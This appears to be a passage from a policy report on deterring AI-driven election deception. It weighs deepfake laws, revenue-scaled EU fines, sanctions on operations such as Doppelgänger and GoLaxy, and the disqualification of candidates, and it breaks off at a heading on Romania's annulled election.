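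The year in jail is a much heavier threat than the fine, particularly to an individual campaign manager. But prosecutors would have to prove an intent to deceive, and the ban covers only the 30 days before the vote, from 4 October. On 2 October, before the ban took effect, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) described a Paxton advert that mixed real and false Talarico statements.

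Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, had already released six AI adverts about Talarico in June, including one that showed him wearing a dress and singing about transgender children. Tuquero (2026) reports that the adverts gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Under the Texas ban, the expected penalty for an advert that stops running before October is zero, however large the fine.

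There is still a case for a short window. In the British experiments, the persuasive effect of AI conversations had mostly worn off after 5 to 10 months. If adverts fade similarly, a June deepfake will have lost much of its effect by November. Targets also have the least time to reply in the last month. A 30-day ban may cover a good share of the harm, but it does nothing about earlier deepfakes that leave lasting false beliefs.

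The 30-day window has already caused one dispute. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September over adverts from the incumbent, Dan Patrick. They showed an AI-generated Goodwin at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign called the advert an obvious parody but later removed it.

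Complaints seem to get some adverts withdrawn even when no fine follows, but other complaints fail. In Wisconsin, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress, sent her opponent Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over a deepfake that showed her promising to take advantage of corruption. Van Orden replied in public with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".

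### How free speech limits the fine

Legislators can't simply raise fines high enough to deter well-resourced campaigns. The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that even lies generally have some protection. A law against deceptive political material therefore has to be narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts little more speech than necessary.

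California's deepfake law applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after, covered parody and satire, and let almost anyone who received the material sue (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*). A federal court blocked it in 2024 and struck it down permanently in 2025. Hawaii's law was struck down in January 2026. The Texas ban still stands, but nobody has challenged it as thoroughly, and a Texas appeals court struck down a broader provision of the same statute. After the California ruling, the R Street Institute, a think tank, judged the Texas and Minnesota bans legally vulnerable. Disclosure rules have generally done better in court.

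Powers Gardner and Cleland propose that legislators punish specific deceptions instead of defining AI. The rules would ban acts such as impersonating a candidate or lying about when to vote, whatever tool the deceiver uses. They would require proof that the speaker knew the claim was false and meant to deceive voters, and they would apply only just before voting and be aimed at campaigns and paid consultants. Such a rule would cover a robocall giving the wrong election date whether the voice was cloned or an actor's, and it wouldn't go out of date when the technology changes.

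Each of these limits makes a law more likely to survive a court challenge, but most of them also lower the chance that a guilty operator is fined. Prosecutors find intent hard to prove, and adverts that run before the window opens aren't covered. Older laws that don't mention AI can also fail to produce a conviction, as in New Hampshire, where a jury acquitted Kramer over the Biden robocall. A narrower law therefore needs a larger fine to deter as much.

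Larger fines run into the same constitutional problem because they also deter lawful speech. Suppose a campaign has made a genuine parody and thinks there is a 5% chance that a court would mistake it for deception. With a $10,000 maximum fine, the expected cost of publishing it is $500. With the $550,000 fine needed in the labelling example, the expected cost is $27,500, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against publishing. A court would have good reason to consider that difference when deciding whether the law discourages lawful speech. The Constitution separately forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court takes to mean fines grossly disproportionate to the offence.

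None of this sets a dollar limit on penalties. Powers Gardner and Cleland describe the California ruling as based on what the law covered and who could sue, not on the size of a penalty. An appeals court upheld Washington State's $24.7 million penalty on Meta against a free-speech challenge, but Meta had broken a rule about disclosing who paid for adverts, and no judge had to decide whether an advert was deceptive. Per-violation fines for failing to label or register synthetic adverts could plausibly grow large in the same way. A large fine for the deception itself would be much harder to defend, especially if the accused can say the advert was a joke.

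## Do penalties scaled to revenue deter better than fixed ones?

European legislators have gone further than American ones in tying fines to the payer's size. Several EU laws cap fines at a percentage of turnover or income, so the same rule can cost Meta billions and a village campaign group a few hundred euros. That removes one weakness of a flat penalty, which is that a large company may barely notice it. But an operator compares its gain with the expected penalty, and its turnover may have little to do with either.

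### What the European rules allow

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore fine a platform for handling an influence operation badly, but the Act doesn't punish whoever ran it. The fine can be up to 6% of the platform's total worldwide annual turnover. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

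A platform that ignores a decision can also face daily penalties of up to 5% of its daily turnover and, in extreme cases, suspension of its service in the EU (Brussels Signal, *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine*, 2026). A platform can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments to change, which the blog EU Law Analysis (2025) compares to a settlement. Smaller platforms answer mostly to national regulators. Calabrese and Müller note that in May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU's top court for failing to set up those regulators properly.

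The EU's political advertising regulation, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. Anyone who places a political advert must label it and disclose who paid and how much. National authorities can fine the sponsor or the company that provided the advertising service up to 6% of its annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. This is the only one of these rules designed to apply directly to political parties and other sponsors. It doesn't cover opinions people post in a personal capacity.

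The EU AI Act requires companies that make generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the ceiling is whichever is lower. The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. For generative systems already on the market by then, legislators postponed the marking duty, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

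The AI Act leaves each member state to set fines in its own law, and a Spanish bill would do so. Popular Science's *Spreading AI-generated content could lead to expensive fines* reported in early 2025 that companies that failed to label AI content could face fines of up to $38.2 million, or between 2% and 7% of global turnover. Those figures seem to be the bill's top tier. The Spanish government's summary put unlabelled deepfakes one tier down, at €500,000 to €7.5 million or 1% to 2% of turnover. The bill still needed approval from the lower house of parliament at that point.

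| Rule | Who can be fined | Base | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | Worldwide annual turnover | 6% |
| Political advertising regulation | Sponsors of political adverts, and companies that provide them | Annual income, budget or worldwide turnover | 6% |
| AI Act, transparency duties | AI developers and professional users | Worldwide annual turnover | €15m or 3%, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
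| Spain's bill, unlabelled deepfakes | AI developers and professional users | Worldwide annual turnover | €7.5m or 2% |

### Whom would a 6% fine stop?

In the running model, an operator using cheap AI (c = 2) nets $5 million, and at p = 0.1 the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter it. A 6% fine exceeds $50 million only if the operator's turnover is above about $833 million. A large technology company's turnover is many times that, but a political party's is far smaller. If a 6% rule applied in Britain, Labour's maximum fine would be about £2.7 million at its 2025 income.

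Under a revenue-scaled fine, a shell company with $1 million in revenue risks at most $60,000, which gives an expected penalty of $6,000 against a gain of $5 million. A fixed cap of $500,000 is nominally higher, although the shell might not be able to pay it. Scaling the fine to revenue therefore weakens it for the kind of company a careful sponsor would use.

A regulator can respond by counting the revenue of the whole group a company belongs to, as EU competition law does, but it then has to decide which businesses belong to the group. When the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, it did not base the fine on the revenues of his other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). Counting group revenue also doesn't reach a sponsor that hires a contractor through intermediaries, because the sponsor doesn't own any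 of them.

All these figures assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine, and so far the Commission hasn't come near it. StartMag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a hefty fine* reports that the Commission fined the shopping site €550 million and that its parent, Alibaba, has €122 billion in revenue. The fine is about 0.45% of that revenue. At that rate, a fine would exceed $50 million only for a company with revenue above $11 billion.

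A turnover-based fine also lacks marginal deterrence if the regulator always charges the same percentage. An operator with a turnover of $100 million faces a $6 million fine whether it sends a thousand messages or 2.5 million. It still gains most by sending 2.5 million, and its expected net gain falls only from $5 million to $4.4 million.

The Commission's practice is better than this in one respect, because a breach that reaches more people should bring a larger fine, up to the ceiling. It calculated its €200 million fine on the shopping site Temu from the nature of the breach, the number of EU users affected and how long the breach lasted, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The daily penalties also add up the longer a platform ignores a decision. For Meta, 5% of daily turnover is about $27 million, so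 14 or 15 months of defiance would cost as much as the 6% fine. But those payments begin only after the Commission has found a breach and ordered a change, which is probably too late for an election.

### Other bases: spending, gain, reach and harm

A fine can also be a share of something other than turnover. The table shows how the same operator would respond to different rules, assuming that c = 2, p = 0.1 and the operator can pay whatever it owes.

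| Rule | Messages sent | Fine if it has to pay | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.5 million | – | $5m |
| Flat fine of $500,000 | 2.5 million | $500,000 | $4.95m |
| 6% of turnover, company with $1m | 2.5 million | $60,000 | $4.99m |
| 6% of turnover, company with $100m | 2.5 million | $6m | $4.4m |
| 6% of turnover, company with $1bn | none | $60m | a loss of $1m if it went ahead |
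| 4% of campaign spending | 2.48 million | about $198,000 | $4.98m |
| Three times the net gain | 2.5 million | $15m | $3.5m |
| $80 a message | 100,000 | $8m | $1m |

#### Campaign spending

A fine of 4% of spending, the rate proposed for large British campaigns, acts as a small tax on each message. At p = 0.1, it raises the expected cost of a $2 message by less than a cent. To bring the operator back to 100,000 messages, the fine would have to be 40 times the operator's spending.

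Cheaper AI makes spending a worse base for fines on some operators. An operator that has already reached everyone who will listen keeps sending 100,000 messages, so its spending falls from $1 million to $200,000 and its 4% fine falls from $40,000 to $8,000, even though the public sees just as many messages. An operator that expands to 2.5 million messages raises its spending to $5 million and faces a larger fine, but its net gain grows by the same factor. The fine stays below the gain in both cases.

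Spending is also easy to hide. Running a network of AI accounts leaves a small software bill, possibly in another country, instead of the invoice that comes with a paid advert. A fine based on spending therefore gives operators a mild reason to move from paid adverts to fake accounts, which are harder to trace.

#### The operator's gain

A fine set as a multiple of the gain targets what the operator is weighing up, but it deters only if the multiple is high enough. If the fine is three times the gain and the chance of being fined is p = 0.1, the operator expects to lose 30% of whatever it makes. It expects to keep the other 70% however many messages it sends, so it still does best by sending all 2.5 million. The fine changes nothing until the multiple exceeds 1/p, which here is 10. Above that, the operator expects to lose money on any campaign and doesn't run one.

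Some gains are easy enough to measure. An influence-for-hire company's contract states a price, and a platform's billing records show what an operation spent on adverts, so a law could plausibly fine contractors and platforms a multiple of what they were paid. A court could not put a dollar value on a party's win in a close election or a state's success in weakening support for Ukraine. It could base the fine on what the operator spent instead, but the fine would again depend on declared spending.

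#### Reach

A fine per message or per view is the only rule in the table that makes the operator send far fewer messages without removing the operator altogether. Platforms already count views, so a regulator could use those counts. *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse*, by Sessa, Miguel Serrano and McNamee of the research group EU DisinfoLab, describes a case that shows how this might work. Before the Polish presidential election, monitors found 279 posts on X, with more than 1.2 million views, linked to the Doppelgänger operation. The Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor whose plans leaked, is behind Doppelgänger.

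Campaigns paid $50 per thousand online video views in 2024. At that rate, 1.2 million views would have cost $60,000, and multiplying by ten to allow for p = 0.1 gives a fine of $600,000. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that attacked German politicians with fabricated news and deepfakes, had more than 25 million views across several platforms, so its fine would exceed $12.5 million. These figures are likely too high, because a glance at a post is probably worth less than a video view, but the method would still give the larger operation a larger fine.

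View counts have problems as a basis for a fine. In another German case, more than 6,000 bots amplified 48 X accounts, and a bot's view persuades nobody. A larger fine isn't very unfair to an operator that inflates its own numbers, but anyone could buy bots to inflate a rival's, and people who share a video to mock it would add to its maker's fine. A regulator could reduce the problems caused by bots by counting only the accounts it believes are real, but it would need the platform's cooperation.

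#### Harm

Becker's theory recommends basing penalties on harm, but for political deception, harm is the hardest base to measure. It depends on how many people believed the message, for how long, and whether they acted on it. Since the effect of AI persuasion fades within months, the estimate also depends on when harm is measured. The same video could change the result of a council race decided by 50 votes and make no difference in a landslide.

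Courts often avoid the question of whether to scale penalties to revenue by awarding fixed sums, as in the civil case over the Biden robocall. In effect, these sums penalize the sender for the number of people reached, but only recipients who sue are paid.

### What economists say against revenue-based fines

Competition authorities have used revenue-based fines for much longer than election regulators have. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, argue that such fines distort companies' behavior and fall more heavily on some companies than on others. They study cartels, which are groups of companies that agree to keep prices high.

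The first distortion is that a fine based on revenue can raise prices. Suppose a cartel sells 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Its profit, (P − 20)(100 − P), is highest at a price of $60. If the cartel expects to lose an average of 10% of its revenue in fines, it keeps only 0.9P on each sale, and its most profitable price rises to about $61.11. The higher price reduces sales and slightly lowers revenue, which lowers the fine, but customers pay more than they would with no fine. A fine based on profit would have left the price at $60.

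The second problem is that a company's revenue is a poor guide to what it gained from a breach. Suppose a supermarket chain with $1 billion in revenue and a consultancy with $5 million each make $1 million from the same breach. At p = 0.1, a fine must exceed $10 million to deter either. A fine of 6% of revenue would be $60 million for the supermarket, six times what is needed, and $300,000 for the consultancy, too little to deter it. Many influence-for-hire companies are presumably more like the consultancy. Under the AI Act's rule for small firms, the consultancy would owe at most $150,000 for an unlabelled deepfake.

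When a penalty cap is based on total sales, a company with many lines of business faces a higher cap than a specialist that commits the same offence. The law therefore penalises diversification and rewards putting risky work in a small separate company.

The usual defense of basing penalties on revenue rather than gain is that revenue is easier to observe. It appears in audited accounts, whereas a cartel's gain depends on what prices would have been without it, which the two sides' economists can dispute for years. A rule that a regulator can apply quickly and defend in court may deter more than a theoretically better rule that it can't. This argument is stronger for political influence operations than for antitrust, because a cartel's gain is monetary and the gain from influencing politics often isn't.

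The European percentages are also ceilings, so the Commission could choose to fine the supermarket just $10 million. The price distortion arises only to the extent that actual fines follow revenue. But the regulator can't exceed the ceiling, so the objection about the consultancy still holds. The AI Act addresses that objection by capping fines at the percentage or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for firms that aren't small.

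There is no good study of whether companies respond more to a scaled fine than to a fixed one of the same average size. The best evidence on individuals, Kaila's study of Finnish speeding tickets, suggests that the two can deter about equally overall, but that the scaled fine deters high earners more than the fixed one does.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission had issued three fines under the Digital Services Act by the summer of 2026, none of which concerned an election. The third was against AliExpress (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AliExpress Hit with $629 Million EU Fine*, 2026).

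| Company | Date | What it did wrong | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of adverts, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data | €120m |
| Temu | May 2026 | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products | €200m |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the same kind of risk | €550m |

The fine on X is the most relevant to influence operations. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that anyone could buy the blue badge, which exposed users to impersonation, and that flaws in the advert archive prevented researchers from examining possible threats. Both breaches lower p, the chance of detection, because a badge makes a fake account harder to recognise and outside researchers are often the first to notice an operation.

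X's $137 million fine was lower than observers had expected. It would be the full 6% of a turnover of about $2.3 billion, so it may have been quite heavy for X as a stand-alone business, but it was trivial for Musk.

X afterwards promised a better search function for its advert archive, more information about each advert, and free access to public data for eligible researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so the result will arrive more than three years after the investigation began.

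X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). AliExpress plans to appeal as well, DW reports. If either company wins, other platforms will presumably lower their estimate of p.

Companies following the AliExpress case also learned that the Commission had given a discount because the Digital Services Act was new, according to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures*. That reason won't last, and repeat offenders should pay more because recurrence is a factor in setting fines. Temu may be the first test. After its fine, it submitted an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)). In November, the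 Commission made a new preliminary finding, this time that Temu had not done enough to *reduce* the risk of illegal products (the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The second finding doesn't prove that the first fine failed, because it may concern conduct from before the fine.

Other cases end without a fine. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission accepted commitments from Meta to make it easier for users to complain about illegal content. The Commission negotiates from a much stronger position than the FEC because it can impose its fine directly, and the company must go to court to overturn it.

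#### Why no fine yet for an influence operation

To establish that a platform broke the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to show that its whole system for assessing and reducing risks was inadequate, not just that a Russian contractor used it. Monitors reported the 279 Doppelgänger posts to X through the form that the Act requires, and X replied that the posts broke no rules. YouTube left up a channel run by Radio Belarus, which is under EU sanctions, months after monitors reported it. These examples are suggestive, but Sessa and colleagues concede that their material is descriptive and second-hand. They wrote the report partly to work out what evidence a regulator would still need.

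The duty also relies on each platform to identify its own risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines how X handled Grok, its built-in AI chatbot. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to undress and sexualise people in real photographs, and at least 23,000 of the resulting images showed children. X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material "low risk".

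Vergnolle argues that X's duty covers every version of Grok, either as part of the service or as a related system, and that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing what to leave out. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, while the US administration pressed European regulators to scale back enforcement. Nobody disputes that child abuse images are illegal, so Vergnolle doubts that the Commission could get far with contested matters like disinformation if it fails here. That seems right as far as proof is concerned, and a case about these images might also be politically easier to pursue than one in which the platform can accuse the Commission of interfering in an election.

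The Commission has at least moved on to harder targets. On 6 November it accused TikTok of letting its recommendation feed draw users into streams of videos about sadness and self-harm. Officials called this the first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Similar recommendations spread political videos, and Calabrese and Müller considered them one of the weaknesses that Romania's cancelled election exposed.

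### Meta's estimates of scam revenue and fines

Companies are rarely seen comparing a fine with a gain, but in November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that did so for scams, not politics. Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from adverts its own systems rated as high risk for fraud, and it expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion. It banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. Meta said that the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud, and that their wider estimate, that 10% of revenue came from scams and banned goods, was rough and included too much.

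On those figures, a fine of $1 billion wouldn't remove the incentive even if it were certain. A fine of 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, about $12 billion, would outweigh the $7 billion a year from risky adverts if Meta thought the chance of paying it was above 58%. Meta's gain is smaller than $7 billion, because it could sell many of the same slots to honest advertisers. If they paid half as much, the gain would be $3.5 billion and the probability needed would fall to 29%. These estimates are rough because they compare Meta's worldwide revenue from risky adverts with a fine from the EU alone.

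If the Commission instead charged Meta the same share of revenue that AliExpress paid, 0.45%, the fine would be about $0.9 billion. That is close to what Meta expected, which suggests that companies plan around the fine regulators are likely to impose. Raising the maximum fine adds little to the expected penalty if companies don't expect regulators to impose it.

On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. It said the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports, and that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post such adverts in bulk. Reaching this preliminary stage took two years and seven months, and Meta can still reply before any decision.

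As one remedy, the Commission suggests that Meta find out who is behind each advert, for instance by verifying advertisers. This could matter for politics too, because verification would make paid influence operations easier to attribute and might therefore raise p more than any change in the ceiling would.

### Meta and Google stop selling political adverts

The political advertising regulation had a large effect on platforms before anyone paid a fine under it. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political adverts in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both had stopped by the time the regulation applied in October 2025. Meta said the requirements were unworkable and created legal uncertainty, and Google cited the regulation's broad definition of a political advert.

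A turnover-based fine could contribute to a decision to stop running political adverts in the EU. Suppose that, however carefully Meta complied, it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fine at the 6% ceiling. That would cost it $12 million a year on average, before paying any staff to check adverts in 27 countries. If its profit from political adverts in the EU were smaller than that, leaving would be the sensible choice. Because the fine is based on the whole company's turnover, the risk is the same however small the political business is. A fine based on Meta's revenue from political adverts would have given it less reason to leave, but would also have deterred less.

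Companies probably left for reasons beyond the size of the fine. The regulation also restricts how advertisers can use personal data to target people, which makes the adverts less valuable, and verifying sponsors takes work whatever the penalty. Washington State's much smaller fixed fines had already led Meta to ban adverts about that state's elections. Companies seem to leave when complying costs more than a small line of business earns, and a fine based on global turnover makes that more likely.

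Much of the harm from Meta's ban on political adverts fell on lawful campaigners. Before the ban, a new party or an independent candidate could pay a few hundred euros to reach voters in one town through Facebook and Instagram. Television, billboards and leaflets need more money or more volunteers. A politician with a million followers can still reach those followers for free, so the ban probably favoured established figures. It also covers adverts on social issues, so a charity can be stopped from advertising about migration or climate change even if it supports no party.

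Voters also lost information about campaigns. When parties advertised openly, the platforms published who paid for each advert and roughly how many people saw it. Campaigners have moved some of their effort to ordinary posts and paid influencers, which often have no such record. The regulation also covers paid influencers, but an authority first has to find out about the payment.

Covert operators had much less to lose from the ban, which applies to adverts that Meta recognises as political, because someone who runs an influence operation has no reason to declare one. Fake advertisers have often got past Meta's checks. Sessa and colleagues report that a single fake page in the Czech Republic ran hundreds of scam adverts under spoofed news headlines and reached millions of users, and that some of the adverts stayed up after monitors had reported them. A fine set as a percentage of Meta's turnover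 gives Meta a reason to look harder for such accounts. But the people who run them owe nothing under the Digital Services Act, and a European regulator cannot collect a percentage of their income if they work in Moscow.

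## What deters states and others whom fines do not reach?

Raising fines usually does not deter foreign states and their contractors, because the fines can rarely be collected from them. Domestic parties, candidates and donors are easier to find and collect from, but winning office may be worth more to them than any fine the law allows.

### Sanctions, indictments and seizures

Governments have four main measures against operators abroad. Sanctions freeze the target's assets in the sanctioning country, forbid people there to do business with the target, and usually stop sanctioned individuals from entering. An indictment exposes the accused to arrest if they travel to a country that would hand them over. In a domain seizure, a court orders the company that manages a web address to take it away from the operator. A foreign-agent law makes it a crime to do political work for a foreign government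 without registering, so it can be used against an operator's helpers in the country that passed it.

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act allows up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In the 2024 case against two RT employees, nearly $10 million allegedly passed through offshore shell companies to Tenet Media, which hired American commentators to make videos. Hacking, but Legal's *Paid, Hidden, and Legal* points out that the two employees live in Moscow and will never stand trial, and that prosecutors charged nobody in the United States. Prosecutors did allege that Tenet's founders privately called their investors "the Russians". Most of the commentators apparently didn't know who was paying them, and someone who doesn't know can't be convicted of acting for a foreign government.

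The Act also applies only when there is a foreign sponsor. The article argues that an American billionaire who sent the same money through the same shell companies would probably have broken no law. The Act's use also depends on who is in power. In February 2025 the US attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal cases only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. That September, a presidential memorandum called for using the Act to investigate non-governmental organisations and citizens with close foreign ties. If the article is right, operators like RT's now face less legal risk, while the administration's domestic critics face more.

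### The AI bot farm

In July 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had seized two domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT had led the development of the bot farm's software, which used AI to create fake people, many of them supposedly American. One, a purported Minneapolis resident named Ricardo Abbott, posted videos of President Putin. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a group that used the bot farm, with the Kremlin's approval and money.

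Each fake account needed an email address. The operators created them on two domains they had obtained from an American provider, so seizing the domains cut off their access to the addresses. X had already removed many of the accounts, and it suspended the rest.

Prosecutors relied on laws unrelated to deceiving voters. The FSB's use of American domains broke the law behind most US sanctions, and the payments for them broke money-laundering law. Earlier sanctions hadn't deterred the FSB, but they gave prosecutors grounds to seize the domains.

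The announcement of the seizure did not mention criminal charges or give the bot farm's budget. Nobody seems to have shown publicly whether the bot farm resumed under other names. Its operators remained free in Russia with their software, and new domains are cheap. The FBI and its partners published a technical description of the software, which may have done more lasting damage than the seizure by helping platforms recognise other accounts made with it.

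### Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency

Doppelgänger has faced far more penalties. Since 2022, its operators have published invented stories on copies of real news sites. The Social Design Agency (SDA) runs it under the supervision of Russia's presidential administration. In July 2023 the EU sanctioned seven people and five organisations over the campaign (EU DisinfoLab, 2024). The US Treasury later sanctioned the heads of the SDA and its partner company Structura (Cybersecurity Help, *US sanctions Russian individuals and firms for cyber influence operations*). In September 2024 the Justice Department (2024) seized 32 of the campaign's domains under money-laundering and trademark laws.

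Governments then sanctioned the agency's staff. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) counts 66 sanctioned people at the agency, 49 of whom Britain added in May 2026. In November the EU sanctioned 30 people, including 24 who worked for the SDA, for acting against democracy or security on Russia's behalf, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

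The agency has kept working. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, found it active before elections in Armenia and in a campaign in Israel, and reported that Kremlin disinformation networks had also supported Viktor Orbán before Hungary's April election. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a new wave of Doppelgänger posts that began on 7 October 2026, aimed at the US midterms, Israel's election and the French presidential race. More than 50 fake personas posted on X, and over 1,000 other accounts spread their posts about 150,000 times in three days. Some links led to copies of Israeli and French news sites, on domains the operators had registered 17 months earlier, in May 2025.

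The operation has persisted, but its October posts drew little authentic engagement. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, uses hacked correspondence to describe a team of hundreds with more failures than successes. One of its better results was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought yachts, which several Republican politicians repeated in 2023. The agency's exact total budget isn't publicly known.

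#### Why sanctions haven't stopped it

Sanctions are easier to impose than fines, but in this case they add little deterrence. Once the EU had frozen the SDA's assets in 2023, the agency had almost nothing more to lose in Europe by running another campaign. Martin (2026) explains in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that the practical effects were similar when the EU listed the agency again in November 2026. The new listing does let the EU later ban transactions involving servers and network equipment. A penalty that a government has not yet used can still influence what the agency does next, so there is a case for reserving some measures and saying clearly what would trigger them.

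Sanctions on employees may work better than sanctions on the company. Lyndell reports that the team includes Foreign Ministry staff and graduates of MGIMO, the university that trains Russian diplomats. These people are more likely than most Russians to want to travel or work in Europe. If some refuse the job or ask for more pay, the operation becomes more expensive. But Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 employees on the EU's list, and nobody has published evidence of resignations.

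Russia's leaders may also care little about sanctions for propaganda, because their country already faces much heavier ones for invading Ukraine. China trades far more with the West, so it has more to lose from sanctions, but it could also retaliate more.

### GoLaxy

The Beijing company GoLaxy shows what happens when governments do very little. An employee unhappy with pay and conditions apparently leaked its documents, according to the New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson, 2025) published them. The company had built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). The profiles don't prove that GoLaxy sent anyone propaganda, and most of the dated documents are from 2020 to 2023.

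GoLaxy's clients include China's internet regulator and a military unit that directs psychological operations against Taiwan, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The United States restricts exports to two of GoLaxy's partners, at least one of them for its role in Xinjiang, but no government seems to have sanctioned GoLaxy itself. Thomson reported in The Register that the company quickly removed references to the technology from its website after the leak. The removal may have made the work harder to see without reducing it.

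The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) puts GoLaxy's 2022 valuation at $44.2 million, but no budget for influence operations is public. A $500,000 fine, even if a foreign court could collect it, would be about 1% of that valuation.

Closing GoLaxy might also achieve little, because its customers could hire a competitor. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese companies that monitor and steer public opinion for profit. No company dominates the market. Since 2016, the central government has required official bodies at every level to respond quickly to public anger online, which created thousands of customers for these companies. Most of the companies' work is domestic, and researchers found that GoLaxy's fake accounts abroad were at an early stage. Ohlberg advises neither exaggerating nor underestimating the companies' impact.

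| Operation | What governments did | Known budget | Did activity resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bot farm | Seized two domains and searched 968 accounts | None published | Unknown |
| Doppelgänger | Sanctioned the agency and dozens of staff, seized 32 domains | No reliable total | Yes, repeatedly |
| GoLaxy | Apparently nothing aimed at the company itself | None published, company worth $44.2m in 2022 | Nothing is known to have interrupted it |

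### Prison, disqualification and lost funding

Unlike the SDA, a domestic politician can be removed from office or barred from standing again. Suppose a candidate has a 45% chance of winning, and an illegal deception would raise it to 50%. If the authorities remove a cheating winner with probability p, a candidate who cheats has a 0.5 × (1 − p) chance of winning and keeping office, which falls below 45% once p is above 0.1. This threshold doesn't depend on how much the candidate values the office, so above it even someone who would pay any fine to become president has no reason to cheat. A ban on standing again would lower the threshold.

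In 2010 a British election court found that Phil Woolas, a Labour MP who had won by 103 votes, had knowingly made false statements about his opponent. It voided the result and barred him from the House of Commons for three years. Voters chose a new MP in January 2011, and Labour won again. The penalty fell on Woolas personally, while voters lost only some time. However, one rival's complaint about one constituency is much easier to judge than a national operation with an unknown sponsor.

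Disqualification should require proof that the candidate took part in the operation or knew about it. Without that requirement, it doesn't deter outsiders, who lose nothing, and it lets them get a candidate disqualified by running a crude operation on the candidate's behalf.

Prison works differently because it punishes whoever gets caught, often a consultant or a junior employee, while the party keeps the gain. The party is still affected indirectly if people demand more money to take the risk or refuse to take it. Prison is also one of the few penalties that could deter a domestic operator who has too little money to pay a fine. But prosecutors have to convince a jury, and they failed to do so in Kramer's case.

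States could withhold some public funding from parties that depend on it. This would in effect be a scaled penalty, since subsidies usually rise with a party's votes or seats. It would have little effect on a party with rich donors, and it can look like an attack on the opposition even when the breach is real. In 2024, Poland's electoral commission rejected the campaign accounts of Law and Justice, which had just lost power, over about 3.6 million złoty of improper support. The party stood to lose several times that amount. A chamber of the Supreme Court sided with the party, but the new government didn't recognise that chamber as a legitimate court.

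Donors are hardest to deter in this way because they don't hold office. A government could ban a donor's companies from public contracts. This would remove the gain for donors who want contracts, but it would also give ministers a way to punish the people who fund their rivals.

### Romania's annulled election

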